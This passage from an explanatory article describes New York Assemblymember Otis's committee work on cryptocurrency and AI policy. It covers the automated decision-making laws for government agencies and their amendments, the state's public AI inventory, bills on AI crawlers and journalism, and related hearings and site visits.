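Committees also hold public hearings, where officials, companies and members of the public testify. A chair can call a hearing during the session on matters before the committee, but needs the Assembly speaker's consent for most other hearings. Otis's committee has often held hearings jointly with other committees, which makes sense for a small committee whose subjects overlap with those of larger ones.

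One joint hearing covered charging infrastructure for electric vehicles. Another examined the energy use and environmental effects of "proof of work" cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared record and earns new coins. This gives each miner a reason to add more machines, so mining can use a lot of electricity.

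The committee has also handled a bill that would protect cryptocurrency buyers by requiring developers of virtual tokens to make certain disclosures in their advertising. The Assembly passed it in May 2024, but it did not become law that year. The Assembly passed a new version in 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

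## Artificial intelligence laws, bills and hearings, 2023 to 2026

Otis's main work on artificial intelligence concerns the software that government uses to make decisions about people. It began with a bill that Kristen Gonzalez, a Democrat who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced in June 2023. Otis introduced the Assembly version, the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), in March 2024. Both houses passed Gonzalez's bill by early June. Hochul signed it on December 21, 2024, as Chapter 674, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543*.

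Otis told City & State that this was his committee's most significant bill of the year. But a chapter amendment replaced its main rules less than two months later, before they took effect.

### The 2024 law and its amendment

The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023) covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions. Under the bill, state agencies needed "meaningful human review" to use such software for state benefits, or for anything with a material effect on people's rights, safety or welfare. A trained person who understood the software's limits had to oversee it and have the authority to change its decisions. An agency could not, for example, let a program reject unemployment claims if nobody could overrule it.

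Each agency also had to assess a system for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and foreseeable misuse before using it and at least every two years afterwards. The agency had to publish the assessment and send it to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before the system went into use. If the assessment found biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system. The text did not define how large a difference between groups counted as bias, so a strict reading could have forced agencies to drop useful tools over small differences.

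Otis sponsored the Assembly version of the amendment, which Hochul signed on February 14, 2025, as Chapter 96, according to Plural's *Relates to the disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools*. The text from the New York State Assembly shows that the amendment removed the human-review requirement and the impact assessments. Instead, each agency must publish a yearly list of the tools it uses for employment decisions such as hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and firing, with each tool's purpose and the date the agency started using it. The requirement covers only software that "materially" automates or replaces a human decision, so a program that ranks applicants for a manager who makes the final choice may fall outside it.

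Hochul wrote that changes were necessary to regulate these systems appropriately, "including by clarifying the disclosures" about employment tools, but the amendment went far beyond clarification. Three days after the signing, Justin (2024) reported in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI* that agencies would have to conduct regular impact assessments and post them online, which was no longer true by mid-February. Justin also reported that Hochul had been reluctant to regulate generative AI and thought the federal government should handle broad oversight, which may explain why so little of the bill survived.

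Labor unions had supported the bill, and state workers kept more of what it offered them than people applying for benefits did. State agencies can't use AI to dismiss employees, cut their hours or take over their existing duties. The amendment dropped a ban on giving software future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, and it set the job protections to expire on July 1, 2028.

### The public AI inventory

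The amendment also added a public inventory of AI systems used by state agencies. The state's Office of Information Technology Services must post it every December 30, using information that agencies submit at least 60 days earlier.

The inventory covers systems that may "directly impact the public". These control or meaningfully influence activities affecting people's safety, welfare or rights. The law's examples include law enforcement, housing, health care, child welfare and eligibility for benefits. The inventory leaves out basic calculations and simple programs that follow preset rules. Otis told City & State that the law was mostly about employment and that the inventory listed tools used "for these purposes", but the inventory section covers considerably more than employment.

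He supports the inventory because people can't object to a tool they don't know is in use. If the public can see the list, he said, someone who knows of problems with a tool can tell the state. This oversight is modest because it depends on outsiders to find the problems and gives them no power to make an agency respond. It can work only if the list is reasonably complete.

The first one was not. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies had reported a total of 19 programs. They ranged from Google Translate, which the Department of State uses on forms, to companion robots that the Office for the Aging provides to lonely older people. Several well-publicized systems were missing:

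- The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but omitted the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.
- The state's homeland security agency listed Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The State Police use it too but do not appear in the inventory at all.
- The Office of Children and Family Services was absent, although a subcontractor uses AI to monitor and train its caseworkers.
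- At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots that the inventory did not include. One of them, in Onondaga County, told Zou that it would take part in the next round.

Dru Rai, the director of the technology office, acknowledged at a budget hearing in February 2026 that the number seemed low. He guessed that agencies had withheld some tools for privacy or safety reasons. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blamed ambiguous guidance. She said an agency might regard software that flags cases for investigation as internal, although it could reasonably count as affecting the public.

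Both explanations are plausible, but the public can't tell which applies to a missing tool. The law lets the technology office withhold information on security grounds, or where the state's Freedom of Information Law allows it, without disclosing that it has done so. Gonzalez blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules, and Zou noted that the final law allows the state to redact details. Gonzalez's original bill also allowed redactions, but it required an agency to publish an explanation of how it had decided to make them.

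One entry shows how the inventory could still be useful. The Labor Department reported using Eightfold, an AI platform that matches job seekers with employers. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over possibly illegal screening practices. At the February hearing, Gonzalez asked Rai how his office was managing such risks, and he replied that the Labor Department was responsible. The department says it completed a risk assessment. Otis had something close to this exchange in mind, though the question came from a senator who already knew the subject well.

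The second inventory is due on December 30, 2026. The technology office says it has given agencies more documentation and training. In June it also changed its policy to require reports from "state agencies" instead of "state entities", which leaves it unclear whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority must report.

### A second attempt in 2025

Otis and Gonzalez tried again within months of the first amendment with a new bill, A8295-D in the Assembly. It would have restored the impact assessments and applied them to nearly every public body in New York, including towns, school districts, public universities and public authorities. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2025) would also have required each body to publish a yearly list of its decision-making tools and tell the legislature which companies supplied them. The state would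 have kept a second inventory for these tools.

The new bill referred to tools "permitted" with meaningful human review, but the section it cited dealt only with publishing lists. It did not repeat the 2024 bill's clear ban on using these systems without such review.

Public-sector unions again supported the legislation. In a July letter to Hochul, the Public Employees Federation (2025), which represents 54,000 state workers, noted that the bill now included local governments and school districts. The state teachers' union, NYSUT (2025), argued that governments often used AI without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected.

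The bill would have been demanding for small governments. A village using a covered tool would have had to test it for discrimination and describe the data used to develop it, which a supplier might not want to reveal. The bill provided no money for this work, making it another of the unfunded mandates Otis has long criticized. The Senate still passed it 59 to 0 and the Assembly 143 to 2, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599*.

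Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. On January 7, 2026, Otis introduced the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2026) to repeal most of it. BillTrack50's *NY S08831* records that the Senate version of this amendment became law five weeks later. The amendment again removed the impact assessments, along with the second inventory and the reports to the legislature. Local governments, schools and public universities must now list only their employment tools, and only "to the extent feasible". Their first lists are due at the end of December 2026. The amendment also extended the job protections to their employees, again until July 2028.

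| Law | Signed | Who is covered | Main requirements for AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 674 of 2024 | December 21, 2024 | State agencies | Human review and published impact assessments |
| Chapter 96 of 2025 | February 14, 2025 | State agencies | Lists of employment tools and a public AI inventory |
| Chapter 711 of 2025 | December 19, 2025 | State and local public bodies | Lists of decision-making tools, impact assessments and a second inventory |
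| Chapter 86 of 2026 | February 13, 2026 | Local governments, schools and public universities | Lists of employment tools where feasible |

In his December 2025 newsletter, Otis said the second bill provided for disclosure of AI tools that government uses "when making consequential decisions". That was true of the bill the legislature passed, but after the amendment, someone whose town uses software to decide on a permit has no right under this law to learn about it.

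Otis sponsored both chapter amendments, but he may not have preferred the weaker rules, since Hochul had a say in the terms. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) said Hochul had long balanced policies backed by groups such as labor unions against those sponsored by industry. On paper, the legislature had the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto. But overrides are very rare in New York, so Otis probably had to choose between a narrow law and none.

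### AI companies and the news

Otis's other main AI bill of 2025 concerned private companies. News organizations complain that AI developers copy their articles and broadcasts without asking or paying, and use them to train models. Developers collect much of this material with crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and copy what they find.

The New York State Assembly's *New York artificial intelligence transparency for journalism act* (2025), or A8595-B, would have required developers to post enough detail about the journalism they had used to identify individual works, list the web addresses their crawlers had accessed, and say whether anyone had removed copyright notices. The rules would have covered systems released since January 2022. A developer would not have had to post these details if it had a written agreement with the news organization and both agreed to keep them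 private. Otherwise, a news organization could have sued for up to $10,000 per violation and asked a court to order the release of records about its own material.

The bill stated that it did not change anyone's rights under federal copyright law. In practice, it would have given publishers evidence for copyright claims, as the Reason Foundation's *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line* pointed out. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected mainly to the burden on developers. It said developers do not normally keep complete logs of every address they access, and that the requirement could be a barrier to entry.

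It also argued that a trained model doesn't store links to its sources, so nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular page. An answer about a novel might come from discussions of the book or from a copy of it. This second argument is weaker, because the bill asked what developers had collected and used, and they can record that without knowing how each item affected the model. The first is more serious for systems already built, since a developer can't list sources it never logged.

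Otis's committee approved the bill, but it did not reach a vote of the full Assembly. LegiList's *A 8595* shows it in the Codes Committee from January 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S08331* shows the Senate version still in its first committee. Both versions expire with the legislative term at the end of 2026.

In May 2026 Otis put forward a narrower bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), aimed at crawlers that hide who operates them. A crawler visiting a news site would have to identify its operator and purpose, and the operator would face civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. News organizations could also seek subpoenas requiring internet providers to identify anonymous operators. The bill largely avoids the problem of missing logs, because an operator can easily say who it is. It would do less to help publishers learn which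 of their articles had already been used to train a model.

The narrower bill passed both houses. The Assembly passed it on June 5, four weeks after its introduction, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026). The Senate vote was 60 to 1, Government Technology reported. In the New York News Publishers Association's *First in the Nation Legislation*, newspaper and broadcasting groups thanked Otis and Michael Gianaris, the Senate sponsor. The groups said millions of automated visits a day often overwhelmed local news sites.

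Civil-liberties groups asked Hochul to reject the bill in a letter published in August (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*). They objected that a news organization could unmask an anonymous crawler operator without first showing any misconduct or injury. The objection is substantial because researchers and archivists also use crawlers, and some may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The law firm Clark Hill had written in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) that the governor was unlikely to act on the session's bills before the November election.

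### Hearings and site visits

Otis's committee held hearings on AI at work with the Labor Committee in 2023 and, joined by the Committee on Governmental Employees, on December 17, 2025. According to the notice for the second hearing, the New York State Assembly's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on New York’s Workforce* (2025), the committees wanted to know how employers and workers were using AI and how it would affect the state's labor market. They cited an estimate that AI could directly affect about 20 percent of workplace tasks, but warned that much of the research was already out of date. Only invited witnesses could testify, for five minutes each. Two days after the hearing, Hochul signed the bill that, once amended, extended the job protections to local government workers.

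Otis has also taken part in roundtables on insurance pricing, financial technology and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set different prices for different customers. The legislature passed a bill in June 2026 to ban surveillance pricing statewide.

The committee has also made site visits. In July 2024 Otis led members to Buffalo, where the state university is the lead campus for Empire AI, a partnership of seven research institutions to develop AI for public benefit. Professors and students showed the legislators projects in public health, cybersecurity and help for students with learning difficulties, according to a New York State Assembly newsletter (2024). The group also met with Microsoft to discuss digital skills training, and Otis attended an IBM briefing on AI in Westchester the same week. In summer 2025 he organized two days of visits in Binghamton, which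 included university research on AI and data center efficiency.

These trips probably helped members understand the technology better than testimony alone would have. But most of the hosts develop AI or benefit from state support for it, so members were likely to hear more about its promise than about people it had harmed.

### Frontier models, chatbots and data centers

The committee also receives bills on the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models. The best known is the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for their developers. BillTrack50 records that the Assembly version went to Otis's committee on March 5, 2025. The legislature passed the act that June and Hochul signed it in December, making New York the second state, after California, with such a law, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy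 Bill*.

BillTrack50's committee list still gives the Assembly version as "in committee". It gives the same status for Otis's own bills on government AI, whose Senate versions became law, so the status does not show that he held this bill back. The bill went first to his committee in the Assembly, but that referral does not indicate his view of it.

In 2025 the committee also received proposals to license advanced AI systems, require independent audits of high-risk ones and make developers liable for certain injuries even if they had not been careless. All would regulate private companies more heavily than the laws Otis has sponsored.

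His December 2025 newsletter described the legislature's AI focus as "transparency, fairness, and quality control" in government use. It named the 2024 law and his two 2025 bills but not the RAISE Act, which had passed six months earlier. That newsletter, his July 2024 newsletter and his City & State interview do not discuss catastrophic risks from advanced AI, a main concern behind frontier-model laws. All three are short pieces about his own work and local matters, so they are better evidence of which subjects he chooses to promote than of how dangerous he thinks AI could become.

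Gonzalez shares Otis's emphasis on transparency but has publicly pressed for more. She criticized Hochul for weakening the 2024 law, while Otis described the amended version to City & State as a success. In October 2026, Gonzalez (2026) discussed bills on AI chatbots and data centers awaiting Hochul's signature in *New York still needs more AI regulation*. Later that month, Hochul signed two chatbot bills. They ban chatbots from posing as humans and from acting as romantic companions to children, according to *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026).

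The data center bill would restrict an industry that was expanding to meet demand for AI. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) put it first among the more than 750 bills the legislature had passed that session. In 2025, Otis had called the growth of AI, data processing and chip manufacturing in New York one of the most exciting developments in the state. He could be enthusiastic about the jobs and still support limits on how data centers operate, but his emphasis differed from that of Gonzalez, who called for more regulation.
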